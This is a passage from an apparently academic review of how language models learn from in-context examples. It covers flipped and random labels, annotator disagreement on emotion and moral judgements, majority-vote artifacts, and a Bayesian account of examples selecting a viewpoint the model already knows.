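None of the models followed the flipped labels perfectly, but all of them responded to them, and the response was growing quickly when the experiment ended. On film reviews, the base Llama model scored 83.4% with two flipped examples, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight. These results show that eight examples are not enough for complete reversal, but they don't support the paper's conclusion that small models are unable to learn reversed labels from a prompt.

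Tasks with more than two answers support Krishna Kumar's argument better, because they show whether a model is following the new labels or is just confused. For news topics, the demonstrations moved each label one place along a cycle, so that world news became "sports", sports became "business" and so on. With eight examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the true topic 43.9% of the time and the rotated one 20.8%. The remaining 35% of its answers matched neither, so the demonstrations had weakened the old meanings of the labels without teaching the new ones.

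The ratio was higher for hate speech than for film reviews in five of the eight models. This may not mean that models give up their priors more easily on a value-laden question, because flipping labels also reverses how often each answer appears. If six of eight examples are labelled "not hate", flipping produces six labelled "hate", and a model that repeats the more common label will seem to have learned the reversal. Wei and colleagues avoided this by using equal numbers of each label, whereas Krishna Kumar drew the examples at random.

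In the same data, Gemma 3 1B scored 42.5% after a single hate-speech example with the correct label and 71.0% when the label was flipped. Four other models also did better with the flipped example. Learning the demonstrated relation would have had the opposite effect, so something else about the prompt was affecting the answers. This may also partly explain the high ratios for hate speech.

### Overriding by copying

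A prompt can override a model's prior knowledge without teaching it a relation between inputs and labels. In Ming Liu's experiment with identical labels, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model identified none of the dogs it was asked about when all eight labels in the prompt were "cat". It identified 42% when one of the eight was "dog".

Ming Liu also examined the layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to see which answer each would give if the model stopped there. In the middle layers, the right answer came out ahead almost every time, even after eight misleading labels, but by the fourteenth of 16 layers it never did. The model had evidently identified the animal as a dog, and later layers replaced that answer with the label from the prompt.

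Real groups can produce one-sided labels. Majorities in India condemned all four behaviours in the earlier survey example, so a prompt with their answers would contain only "wrong". A model might then answer "wrong" about drinking alcohol because no other verdict appears in the prompt. If most Indians gave the same answer, the model would get credit for understanding Indian opinion. A simple precaution would be to include at least one behaviour that most Indians accept.

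### When the model states the rule

In all of these experiments, the model gives a label, which shows its rule only indirectly. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) asked models to write the rule down. OpenAI's GPT-4o received a task description and 30 examples divided into two groups, and proposed five hypotheses about what set one group apart. The researchers then measured how accurately each hypothesis classified new items.

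The five tasks were finding funny Reddit posts, unhealthy comments, genuine hotel reviews, signs of pneumonia in X-rays, and cases where a model had described objects that were not in a picture. Humour and unhealthy conversation are the most value-laden of these. The average accuracy of the best hypothesis was 68.6% both with correctly labelled examples and with no examples. For unhealthy comments, accuracy was 70.0% with examples and 70.3% without. For funny posts, it was 65.8% with examples and 64.1% without.

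Flipping all the labels changed accuracy by less than three points on most tasks and by about 4.5 points on hotel reviews. The layout of the examples made some difference. Flipping lowered the average accuracy of the best hypothesis from 68.6% to 65.2% when the researchers sorted the examples into two groups, but only from 67.9% to 67.5% when they wrote a label after each example.

Accuracy can change little even when many answers change. On hotel reviews, flipping the labels changed nearly half of the predictions, although accuracy fell by only a few points. The hypotheses were not very accurate to begin with, so newly correct predictions could offset many of the new errors. On the other four tasks, few predictions changed.

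In a smaller test, Liu, Yu and He asked the model for a hypothesis about positive sentiment and for the examples that supported it, with up to five of the six positive examples replaced by negative ones. The model mostly chose examples that fitted the usual meaning of "positive" and left out the negative ones, even when the negative ones outnumbered the positive five to one.

This may have been a reasonable response to the prompt, because the instruction named the property to look for, and five examples that plainly lacked it could have been mistakes. A person asked to describe funny posts might also ignore dull ones labelled "funny". But the result is worrying for values. If a community has an unusual sense of humour, the model could treat the community's examples as mistakes and attribute an ordinary sense of humour to it.

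### From dozens of examples to thousands

More examples make it less plausible that unexpected labels are mistakes. They also make the labels matter more. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023) found this in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, using requests to automated assistants that had to be sorted into dozens of possible labels. A separate program selected the examples most similar to each new request, and about 110 fitted in the prompt.

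When Milios and colleagues shuffled the labels among the selected examples, accuracy fell further as the number of examples rose. Shuffling hurt larger models more, both on these tasks and on a dataset about emotions, which they attribute to larger models learning more of the false relation. Accuracy still stayed well above chance, probably because the label names gave the models useful information.

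The selection method may exaggerate the trend. The few examples most similar to a request are likely to share a label, so shuffling their labels changes little. A longer list contains a wider variety of labels, so shuffling gives more of the examples a wrong one. Kossen and colleagues drew their examples at random and also found that random labels did more harm as the number of examples grew. The trend is therefore probably real, but its size in the Milios experiment is uncertain.

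The researchers also replaced the label names with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on. On the assistant requests, accuracy started lower than with the original names but improved at a similar rate with more examples. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that models can learn arbitrary names if they see enough examples.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, used up to 3,000 examples, all with correct labels. Across five classification datasets with between 6 and 151 labels each, a version of Llama 2 adapted to long prompts gained an average of 36.8 percentage points between 10 examples and 1,000. On the dataset with 151 labels, a prompt with ten examples omits at least 141 labels, so part of the gain must come from seeing the missing labels in use.

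Bertsch and colleagues attribute the gains to the model finding relevant examples and using their labels, so a longer list helps mainly because it is more likely to contain a close match. The gains do not seem to come from combining all the examples into one complicated rule. Accuracy was nearly the same when the model processed each demonstration together with only nearby ones, while the new question could still draw on all of them. Choosing similar examples for each question also mattered less as the list grew. On a dataset of banking queries, it raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one example and by 4.9 points with 1,500.

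If the same explanation holds for opinions, a long list of a person's answers would help the model most with questions similar to ones the person had already answered. Their views on five taxes could help it predict their view on a sixth. Those views might be much less useful for predicting their view on euthanasia, unless the model could recognise a broader outlook linking the two subjects.

Larger models needed fewer examples. Bertsch and colleagues gave between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations from the dataset with 151 labels to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, both leading models of 2024. Accuracy rose, then levelled off early. Part of the improvement was in format, because the models gave fewer answers that were not on the list of labels.

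Testing whether many examples can overcome a model's prior expectations requires labels that contradict those expectations. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) did this with flipped labels. Ming Liu cites it as showing that many examples can overcome a model's biases, while Krishna Kumar cites it as showing that smaller models have trouble reversing labels even with hundreds of examples. Both could be true, since model size and the number of examples both make a difference.

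In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) adapted one of Agarwal and colleagues' tasks for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the models in Krishna Kumar's study. The model had to label financial news as "positive", "neutral" or "negative", with the meanings of the labels rearranged. Most of the paper's experiments instead used up to 128 examples of a character, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, answering yes or no to questions about what it would say.

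The model's answers changed little at first, then shifted quickly towards the character's and levelled off. Bigelow and colleagues attribute the sudden shift to evidence gradually building up for one of two possibilities. Researchers could draw opposite conclusions about the same model depending on whether their test stops before or after the shift. Learning the rearranged sentiment labels took many more examples than learning the characters.

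For the character questions, the answer that fitted the character was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model could not succeed by agreeing with everything. But a psychopath is a familiar type, and the model had probably learned in training how one would answer. Its success is therefore better evidence that examples can bring out a known outlook than that they can teach a new one.

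Some unfamiliar rules remain hard to learn from a prompt. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) gave models strings of 20 ones and zeros and asked for "even" or "odd" at each position, a task also taken from Agarwal and colleagues. With 100 examples in the prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 20% of the strings completely right. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 barely reached 2% with 300 examples. Gemma scored 100% when the researchers instead trained its weights on about 100 examples.

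A similar difference appeared with flipped labels. Gemma had to say whether a series of steps led back to the starting point, but with "yes" and "no" reversed. This is hard in two ways, because the model has to solve the puzzle and then reverse the answer. Still, training on the examples worked much better than only putting the same examples in the prompt, which gave poor results.

### From right answers to opinions

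On tasks with right answers, there is now fairly strong evidence that models use the pairing of inputs and labels, and use it more as examples accumulate. They can learn new names for familiar categories, and sometimes new categories. It is less certain how far they can override a strong prior. The clearest failures come from older or smaller models, or from prompts with only a few examples. None of the flipped-label results here comes from the strongest models of late 2026.

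Most of these studies did not test opinions. Several included hate speech, and Pan and colleagues included stance, but they scored the models against a single set of labels for each dataset and did not test whether examples from one group of raters would lead a model to apply that group's standard. The character questions come closer to testing this, but each character was an exaggerated type with consistent answers.

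Real opinions also rarely reverse a model's prior completely. Suppose a model's prior agrees with a person on 80% of moral questions. In a prompt with 30 of that person's answers, about 24 will match the prior and six will not. This prompt looks much like one in which an experimenter has flipped a fifth of the labels at random, where the best response is to ignore the flipped labels. But the person's six unexpected answers may be the only evidence of what makes their views distinctive.

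Thirty examples may not be enough to tell these cases apart. If the person objects to anything that involves deceiving a relative, and four of the six unexpected answers concern such deception, a model could notice the pattern. If each unexpected answer is about a different subject, the model has little evidence of a pattern. With 1,000 answers, about 200 would be unexpected, and a consistent principle would be much easier to distinguish from noise. But few people have answered 1,000 moral questions, so a model will usually have far fewer answers to learn from.

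## Emotion and moral judgements, where annotators reasonably disagree

Some datasets keep each annotator's answers, so researchers can study real disagreement instead of labels that an experimenter has altered. In several of these datasets, annotators mark every emotion or moral concern they find in social media posts. One tweet reads "But guess what? I'm sober". Annotators could reasonably mark joy, surprise or, if they hear some bitterness in it, sadness.

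The studies below mostly use three such datasets. SemEval has tweets labeled for 11 emotions. GoEmotions has Reddit comments labeled for 27 emotions, which the researchers merged into seven groups, such as anger, joy and admiration. The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus has labels for six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Annotators can mark several labels for a text or none.

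Each answer is a set of labels, so the usual metric is the Jaccard score, which is the number of labels that the model's answer and the gold answer share, divided by the number that appear in either. If the gold answer is joy and optimism and the model answers joy and surprise, the score is 1/3.

### How far gold labels move the answers

Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, compared a model's answers after two kinds of prompt. For the posterior, meaning the model's answers given real evidence, they drew texts with their true labels, from p(x, y). For the prior, they drew texts and labels independently, from p(x)p(y), so an angry comment might be labelled "joy, optimism".

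Like permuted labels, the independent draws keep the format and, roughly, the frequency of each answer. Because they take whole label sets from the dataset, they also preserve which emotions tend to occur together. The researchers tried prompts without examples and prompts in which a coin toss decided each emotion, but answers to these prompts matched the gold labels less well.

They then measured what they call the pull of the prior:

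pull = similarity(posterior, prior) − similarity(posterior, gold).

The pull was mostly positive on SemEval and GoEmotions with 5 to 25 examples. Even with gold labels in the prompt, the models' answers were more like the answers they gave when the labels were mismatched than like the gold answers. The pull was strongest in GPT-3.5, and stronger in Llama 2 70B than in Llama 2 13B. GPT-3.5 still had a positive pull on SemEval with 85 examples chosen for similarity to the question.

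A model can learn from examples and still show a positive pull. Suppose a model's prior is right on 40 of 100 questions, and examples with gold labels correct 20 of its 60 errors without causing new ones. Its answers now match the gold labels on 60 questions and its own prior on 80, so the pull is positive.

The scores are better evidence. Models seldom scored higher with gold labels than their best score with mismatched labels, and GPT-3.5 scored about the same with either. In apparent contrast, *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) found that examples mostly improved models' answers on another emotion task. But it compared prompts with examples to prompts without any, so the improvement could have come from the format.

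Chochlakis and colleagues also tested whether the task was simply too hard. They replaced the gold labels in the prompt with labels the model had produced in the prior condition, and scored its new answers against labels produced in the same way. GPT-3.5's score nearly doubled, so it could evidently handle the format and produce labels close to its own. But adding more examples did not improve the larger models' scores even here, probably because they were answering as they would have without the examples.

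However, the prior answers varied about as much as the ordinary ones when the researchers changed the random labels or the example texts, so these priors were not fixed opinions. Chochlakis and colleagues accept that their measure is only a proxy for a true prior.

The apparent effect of size is the reverse of what Wei and colleagues found with flipped labels, where larger models followed the prompt more closely. Reversing "positive" and "negative" takes one simple rule, but 25 examples may not make clear any rule behind a dataset's emotion labels, so a larger model might reasonably rely more on its training there. The evidence about size is thin, because the two Llama 2 models are the only pair from one family and the researchers could not control for differences in post-training.

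### What a majority vote does to labels

Perhaps the models made little use of the gold labels because the labels were inconsistent. Benchmarks usually combine several annotators' answers by majority vote, which can produce a set of labels that no single annotator chose.

Suppose three annotators mark the moral concerns in a comment about a worker who was fired for defending a badly treated colleague. Ana marks care and equality, Ben marks care and loyalty, and Chloe marks equality and loyalty. Each concern gets two of the three votes, so the majority "gold" answer includes all three, although each annotator marked only two.

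A majority vote can also make labels inconsistent across texts. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset whose labels depend mainly on whether the annotator is a Democrat or a Republican. If the dataset's creators assign annotators at random, some texts will get mostly Democrats and others mostly Republicans. Two nearly identical comments could then receive opposite labels, and a model could not infer a single outlook that explains them all. The researchers think this inconsistency mattered more in their prompts, where the majority answer usually did match some annotator's.

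The experiment used five annotators from the moral dataset and six from GoEmotions, grouped so that those in each group had labelled many of the same texts. Each prompt had 45 examples. Within a group, every prompt used the same texts in the same order, and only the labels changed, coming either from one annotator or from the majority. The six models were Llama 2 and Llama 3 in two sizes each, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

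For each model, the researchers ranked the majority labels against the individual annotators. These are averages of the ranks they report for the six models, where 1 is best.

| What they ranked | Moral concerns (6 places) | Emotions (7 places) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match with the prior | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Score with true labels in the prompt | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Improvement over the prior | 4.0 | 3.8 |
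| Middle of the ranking | 3.5 | 4.0 |

On moral concerns, the models predicted the majority labels worse than almost any individual annotator's labels, and three of the six models predicted the majority labels worst of all. On emotions, the majority labels ranked only slightly below the middle of the individual annotators. Chochlakis and colleagues report that the majority labels ranked at the 22nd percentile on average, which combines a large effect on moral concerns with a small one on emotions.

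They also conclude that majority labels benefited less from being in the prompt, because their improvement ranked at the 39th percentile on average. But their percentile scale gives last place 0 and first place less than 100, so a middle rank is at about the 42nd percentile, and the improvement was about average. Majority labels scored badly largely because they started further from the models' priors, at least on moral concerns.

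The correlations across annotators fit this account. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, models scored higher for annotators whose labels were closer to the prior, and the relationship was statistically significant in 11. Models tended to improve more for annotators whose labels were further from the prior, although a low starting score also leaves more room to improve. Models often did better for annotators who disagreed with the majority than for those who agreed with it. Of 24 correlations between closeness to the majority and either score or improvement, 17 were negative. Six of the negative correlations and one positive correlation were significant.

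This last pattern is suggestive at best. Each correlation rests on five or six people, the same people recur for every model, and the researchers did not correct for running many tests. The test sets had 100 texts or fewer. The researchers also compressed the open models to save memory, which affected the comparison. At the usual compression, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 had an F1 score of 0.078 on majority moral labels and 0.090, 0.243 and 0.122 for three individuals. (F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds.) With less compression, the majority score rose to 0.124, the same as for two of the three individuals.

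One annotator provided a clearer test of learning because, unlike the others, this person marked "authority" even when a comment only mentioned an authority figure. With the annotator's real labels in the prompt, the F1 score for authority rose in all six models, from an average of 0.18 to 0.27. The score for equality, which the researchers picked at random as a comparison, rose in four models and fell in two. This suggests that models can learn an individual's unusual but consistent standard. The researchers caution that the annotator's frequent use of the authority label may also have helped. Some equality scores also rose more than any authority score did.

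Using one person's labels did not make the models good at the task. Even for the annotator they predicted best, whom the researchers chose after seeing the results, the models scored well below Demux, a much smaller classifier trained on the dataset. Demux had already beaten them by more than 50% on GoEmotions in the first study. The comparison is uneven because Demux learned from a whole training set and the models saw only dozens of examples, but its success shows that the labels contain patterns a program can learn.

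Individual moral judgements also contain such patterns. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that classifiers for moral concerns in tweets had F1 scores 10.2% higher on average when each annotator had a separate trained component. Majority voting can therefore explain only part of the language models' difficulty.

### Majority labels and the spread of opinion

In a more recent experiment, majority labels did best on some datasets. In *Seeing All Sides*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to judge hate speech, offensive language, abuse, sexism and irony. Some prompts told the model to consider different perspectives, such as those of Muslim immigrants when judging tweets about Brexit.

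The researchers compared three forms of label that a model could give: a single majority verdict, a list with one verdict per annotator, or a probability for each verdict. Any examples in the prompt used the same form. They then measured how far the model's probabilities were from the split among annotators, using a distance that is zero when the two are identical. The table gives the best result for each dataset.

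| Dataset | Texts with full agreement | Best form of label | Distance without examples | Distance with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, hate speech | 69% | majority | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| English, offensive language | 42% | majority | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| English, abuse | 86% | majority | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Arabic, sexism | 65% | probabilities | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Italian, irony | 64% | probabilities without examples, individual verdicts with them | 0.13 | 0.13 |

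Muscato and colleagues suggest that majority labels work well when annotators mostly agree, as they did about abuse and hate speech. The offensive-language dataset doesn't fit this explanation, since it had the least agreement and majority labels still did best. Differences in language don't clearly explain the results either, because each non-English dataset also involved a different task.

These results don't conflict much with the Chochlakis study. Majority labels also did best in English when the prompt had no examples, so their advantage cannot have come from what the model learned from the examples. It may have come from how the model expressed its answer. When a model gave one verdict, the researchers read the probabilities from its internal scores, which may be more accurate than probabilities that a small model writes out. The few-shot prompts also had only one example per verdict,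 which is very little for learning anyone's standard.

The two studies also had different targets. Muscato and colleagues wanted to predict how a group would divide, which a model can do without knowing how any member would answer. It can even do this while judging individual texts poorly, because an answer near 50–50 is never very far from the split among people who often disagree. For sexism in Arabic texts, the best model using probabilities picked the majority verdict only 51% of the time.

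### When the answer is already in the prompt

When a model's label differs from the gold label, the model may have failed to learn the annotators' standard, or the gold label may be a mistake. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, tried to separate these two explanations with a "label-in-a-haystack" test. They included a text and its label among the examples, then asked the model to label that same text. The instructions described the ordinary task and did not mention copying.

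A model could get a perfect score by repeating the label in its prompt. On SemEval, the more capable models repeated most but not all of the gold labels, far more than they could predict when the labels were not in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the gold label with a random one, the models repeated the label much less often. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 then gave answers closer to the gold label than to the random one, even though only the random label was in the prompt.

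Moving the example around a prompt with 15 other examples made little difference, even when it came immediately before the question, so its position does not explain the result. Smaller models were more likely to copy whatever label they were shown.

The contrast was weaker on the other datasets. On GoEmotions, only a few combinations of model and prompt length clearly separated gold labels from random ones. On the moral concerns dataset, some models repeated random labels more often than gold ones. The researchers suspect this is because many texts in that dataset have no moral label, whereas the random labels always included at least one.

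Six student researchers then judged whether the original SemEval labels were reasonable.

| Model | Labels it repeated: judged reasonable | Labels it changed: judged reasonable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 25 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42 of 60 | 12 of 39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

GPT-4 mostly changed labels that the reviewers also found unreasonable, and they preferred its replacement to the original by 41 to 15. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, the difference between repeated and changed labels was not significant. All six reviewers were men aged 20 to 28, so their idea of a reasonable reading may not be widely shared.

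In the same study, the reviewers compared gold labels with predictions GPT-4 made without the answer in the prompt. They preferred the prediction 28 times and the gold label 32 times. Some of the predictions that the first study counted as errors may therefore have been defensible readings.

Retraining Demux gave little evidence that the corrected labels were better. When Chochlakis and colleagues corrected only the training labels, its F1 score fell from 0.652 to 0.642 on GoEmotions and from 0.689 to 0.680 on SemEval. It rose by at most 0.003 when they corrected the test labels as well. The corrected labels may have been a little more consistent, but they did not help the classifier predict the original annotators' choices.

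### Whose judgement counts as plausible

In the haystack test, models given 15 examples repeated different individuals' labels at similarly high rates, although some pairs of annotators had an average overlap as low as 0.43. Models that accepted only their own first choice would have rejected the labels of most dissenting annotators. The models repeated majority labels less often than individuals' labels, which supports the earlier suggestion that voting makes labels less coherent.

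The researchers also used a dataset of sentences containing slurs that LGBTQ people have reclaimed. Each sentence has two judgements of whether it is harmful, one assuming that the writer belongs to the group and one assuming that the writer is an outsider. A sentence can be harmless in the first case and harmful in the second. The researchers used one set of judgements in each prompt without stating which, so only the labels indicated which assumption applied.

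The models repeated the outsider judgements more reliably, but the more capable ones also judged in-group uses harmless, and did so more often when given more examples. This is good evidence that a few labels can shift a model between two standards for the same sentences, even when one standard conflicts with its training to avoid offensive language.

It is weaker evidence that the labels taught the models a standard. The prompt contained the answer for the sentence in question, so a model only had to accept the judgement, not predict it. As with the psychopath character, the models had probably seen both perspectives in training.

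The experiments as a whole could mean that models ignore the values in people's labels and answer from their own priors, or that they discount labels that look like noise and use the rest. The haystack results favour the second reading for the stronger models, because those models treated gold and random labels very differently.

But both could come from the same process. A model that discards implausible labels will also discard some sincere ones, just as it might discard a community's unusual sense of humour. About a third of the labels that GPT-4o mini changed were reasonable to the reviewers. The result for the annotator with the unusual standard for authority suggests that models can accept an unusual judgement if it is consistent, but it covers only one person and one label.

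Newer work on toxic language also found that priors are hard to shift. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on five datasets that define toxicity differently. Definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors models made when given just the task name. They corrected 20.8% of the errors when a model had reported more than 90% confidence in its wrong answer. Four examples alone raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 81.5%.

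Four examples are again very few, and an "error" here means a departure from one dataset's policy. The models did respond when the researchers gave them a definition from another dataset. The narrowest definitions led them to label too few texts as toxic, by up to 12 percentage points, and the broadest too many, by up to 13. Casanova and colleagues found that the models' confidence barely changed, so it did not reveal that the definition was wrong for the dataset.

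Examples from a single annotator have worked better in some recent tests. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten of a person's sarcasm ratings and asked it to predict that person's rating of a new reply. Its average error was 17% of the scale, while always giving the most frequent rating produced an error of 24%. On irony, GPT-4o was wrong 29% of the time, compared with 32% for always giving the most frequent answer. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B did worse than always giving the most frequent answer. Some of the success came from imitating rating habits, such as one annotator's tendency to choose the middle of the scale when rating paraphrases.

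Training a model to use examples of a person's answers may matter as much as the examples themselves. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* reports that a 12-billion-parameter model without extra training got 34% of irony judgements wrong, even with about 16 of each person's answers in the prompt. After training on prompts built from other annotated data and from the irony dataset itself, it got 29% wrong, or 31% with only one of the person's answers in the prompt.

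The newest models in these experiments date from early 2025, and most of the Chochlakis results come from Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Their low scores show how those models handled a few dozen labels at most. A stronger model might recognise an unusual standard from fewer labels, or have a firmer prior about what counts as a reasonable reading.

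## How examples can select a viewpoint the model already knows

A model that keeps plausible labels and replaces implausible ones may be checking how well each label fits the outlooks it learned in training. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief from evidence, makes this idea precise. Here the belief is about whose answers are in the prompt, and the evidence is the answers themselves. The rule then gives numerical predictions of how gold, random and flipped labels should affect the model's answers to questions of opinion.

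### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a training document usually keeps to one subject and style. A model therefore predicts the next word better if it infers what kind of document the text comes from. In a short biography, for example, a nationality often follows a name. When a prompt gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish".

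The paper's term for the hidden property that shapes a document is its "concept". Written as a sum, its formula for the model's prediction is

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the concepts the model has learned. The model averages the answers that would follow from each concept, and concepts that fit the prompt better get more weight. If the examples leave only one concept with any real weight, they have selected it. On this account, in-context learning is task recognition.

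Xie and colleagues prove that selection works in a simplified setting where each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and produces a word at each one. Each concept gives those moves different probabilities. Unlike these documents, prompts jump from one example to the next. A prompt might go from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's, while a biography would go on to Einstein's occupation. If each example provides more evidence for the right concept than these jumps take away, the model's predictions approach the best possible as the number of examples grows.

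The researchers also trained small models on about 10 million tokens of invented text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept or when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training text.

Human writing doesn't come from a tidy list of concepts. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts. It is better to treat the theory as a description of what selection would look like, and then check real models against it.

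The theory helps explain why random labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments, since the inputs and label words can identify the task on their own. Opinion surveys are different because Brazilians and Indonesians answered the same questions, so only the labels can indicate which country's answers are in the prompt. Random labels should therefore do more damage when a model has to infer whose opinion to report than when it has to infer that it should judge sentiment.

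### Ten answers and two outlooks

For two viewpoints, A and B, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

log [P(A | answers) / P(B | answers)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ log [P(yᵢ | xᵢ, A) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, B)].

The left side is the log-odds on A after the answers, and the first term on the right is the log-odds before them. Each answer yᵢ to a question xᵢ adds a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable that answer is under A than under B. An answer equally likely under both adds nothing, even if the question is controversial.

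Suppose a prompt contains ten moral questions. People with outlook A answer "wrong" to five of them and "not wrong" to the other five, each with probability 0.8. People with outlook B give the opposite answer to each question with the same probability. An answer that fits A therefore has probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, so it multiplies the odds for A by 4, and an answer that fits B divides them by 4. Suppose also that B is much more common in the training text, so the model starts with odds of 1 to 16 for A.

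| Answers fitting A | Answers fitting B | Calculation | Odds on A | Probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 4¹⁰ / 16 | 65,536 to 1 | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 4⁶ / 16 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 6 | 4 | 4² / 16 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 4⁰ / 16 | 1 to 16 | 6% |

Two wrong labels out of ten hardly change the conclusion, but four leave the model undecided. An experimenter who corrupted a fifth of the labels might see no drop in accuracy and decide that labels don't matter, even though the labels are the only evidence for A in the prompt.

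Random labels fit A half the time on average, so their effects cancel and the model returns to its prior. It then mostly answers as B would, and scores well if B is the target. But in about one random set in six, at least seven of the ten labels fit A by chance, which raises the odds on A to 16 to 1 or more.

Shuffling the labels has the same average effect here, because A's usual answers contain five of each verdict. Flipping the labels makes all ten answers fit B, with odds of almost 17 million to 1 in favor of B. The flipped examples therefore select a second viewpoint the model already knows, much as Germany's flipped survey answers pointed to India.

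### A third outlook

Which labels are wrong makes no difference unless the model knows more than two outlooks. Suppose it also knows a third, C, which usually answers the first eight questions as A does and the last two as B does, and which has the same prior probability as A. The table compares two sets of labels that each describe A with 80% accuracy.

| Where the labels depart from A | Labels fitting A | Labels fitting B | Labels fitting C | Probability of A | Probability of C |
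| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last two questions | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6% | 94% |
| First two questions | 8 | 2 | 6 | 94% | 6% |

In the upper row, the two errors are exactly the answers a person with outlook C would give, so the model treats the whole set as C's. In the lower row, the errors match no outlook the model has learned, so it treats them as random departures from A's answers. If people with outlook A usually answer "wrong" to the next question and everyone else usually answers "not wrong", the model gives "wrong" a probability of 24% after the upper set and 76% after the lower set.

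So the accuracy of a set of labels does not determine what they convey. Wrong labels do the most harm when together they match another group's views. Correct labels can also fit another group, as with the four Brazilian verdicts, which fitted Indonesia equally well.

### Choosing the most informative answers

If models work roughly like this, examples that separate the target viewpoint from the model's usual one should help more than random examples. *PICLe* (Choi and Li, 2024) tested this on 99 "personas", which included personality traits, political views and moral beliefs. For each persona, the model read statements and answered whether it would say them. Half the statements fitted the persona, so always answering "yes" would score 50%.

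To choose examples, Choi and Li trained a copy of the model on the persona's statements and gave each statement x a score:

log P(x | persona copy) − log P(x | original model).

Statements score highest when they are much more probable under the persona than under the model's ordinary behaviour. The prompt then included the three highest-scoring statements. The results are the percentages of answers that matched the persona.

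| Prompt | Llama 2 7B Chat | Vicuna 7B | GPT-J 6B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | 65.5 | 50.1 | not reported |
| Persona's name | 53.9 | 50.0 | not reported |
| One-sentence description | 74.9 | 50.4 | not reported |
| Three random examples | 79.7 | 72.8 | 58.4 |
| Three chosen examples | 88.1 | 78.6 | 67.0 |

Format could explain part of the gain from no examples to three random ones. Chosen examples added another 6 to 9 points, which format cannot explain because they had the same format as the random ones and differed only in which statements they contained. This is good evidence for selection by likelihood.

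However, the method needs a lot of information about the persona. Choi and Li set aside 700 labelled statements per persona for training the copy and choosing examples, far more than anyone has for most people or small communities. The statements are also more revealing than ordinary survey questions, since one like "I treat people coldly" gives information about the speaker even without a label.

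### Steady evidence and a sudden shift

Bayes' rule also predicts how behaviour should change as examples accumulate. Suppose the odds against a viewpoint start at 4,096 to 1 and each example multiplies the odds in its favour by 4. After three examples, the viewpoint's probability is 1.5%. The next five raise it to 6%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 94%. Every example adds the same amount of evidence, but the probability barely moves at first, then rises quickly, then levels off.

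This S-shaped curve matches the sudden shift that Bigelow and colleagues found with the psychopath and the moral nihilist. Their other three characters were a Machiavellian, a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. For each of 25 prompt lengths, from no examples to 128, they drew 100 random sets of examples and averaged the probability that the model gave to the character's answer. They then fitted an equation:

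log-odds on the character = b + γN^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples, b is the prior log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is a discount. With α = 0, every example counts in full. With α = 0.5, the total evidence grows with the square root of N, so 100 examples provide only ten times as much evidence as one.

Bigelow and colleagues added the discount to the simple form of Bayes' rule above because earlier studies had found that models gain less from each additional example. The discount may be partly reasonable, since two nearly identical statements reveal less than two different ones. But the fitted equation therefore describes a learner that uses less of the evidence than the simple rule would.

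They also tried to change the prior directly, through "activation steering". This adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal numbers, which the researchers obtain by comparing its internal state on contrasting examples. If steering changes only the prior, it should add a constant to the log-odds, so that the model needs fewer or more examples before it shifts but the curve keeps its shape. With a steering strength of m, the number of examples at which the character becomes more likely than not is

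N* = [−(b + am) / γ]^(1/(1−α)),

where a is the effect of one unit of steering.

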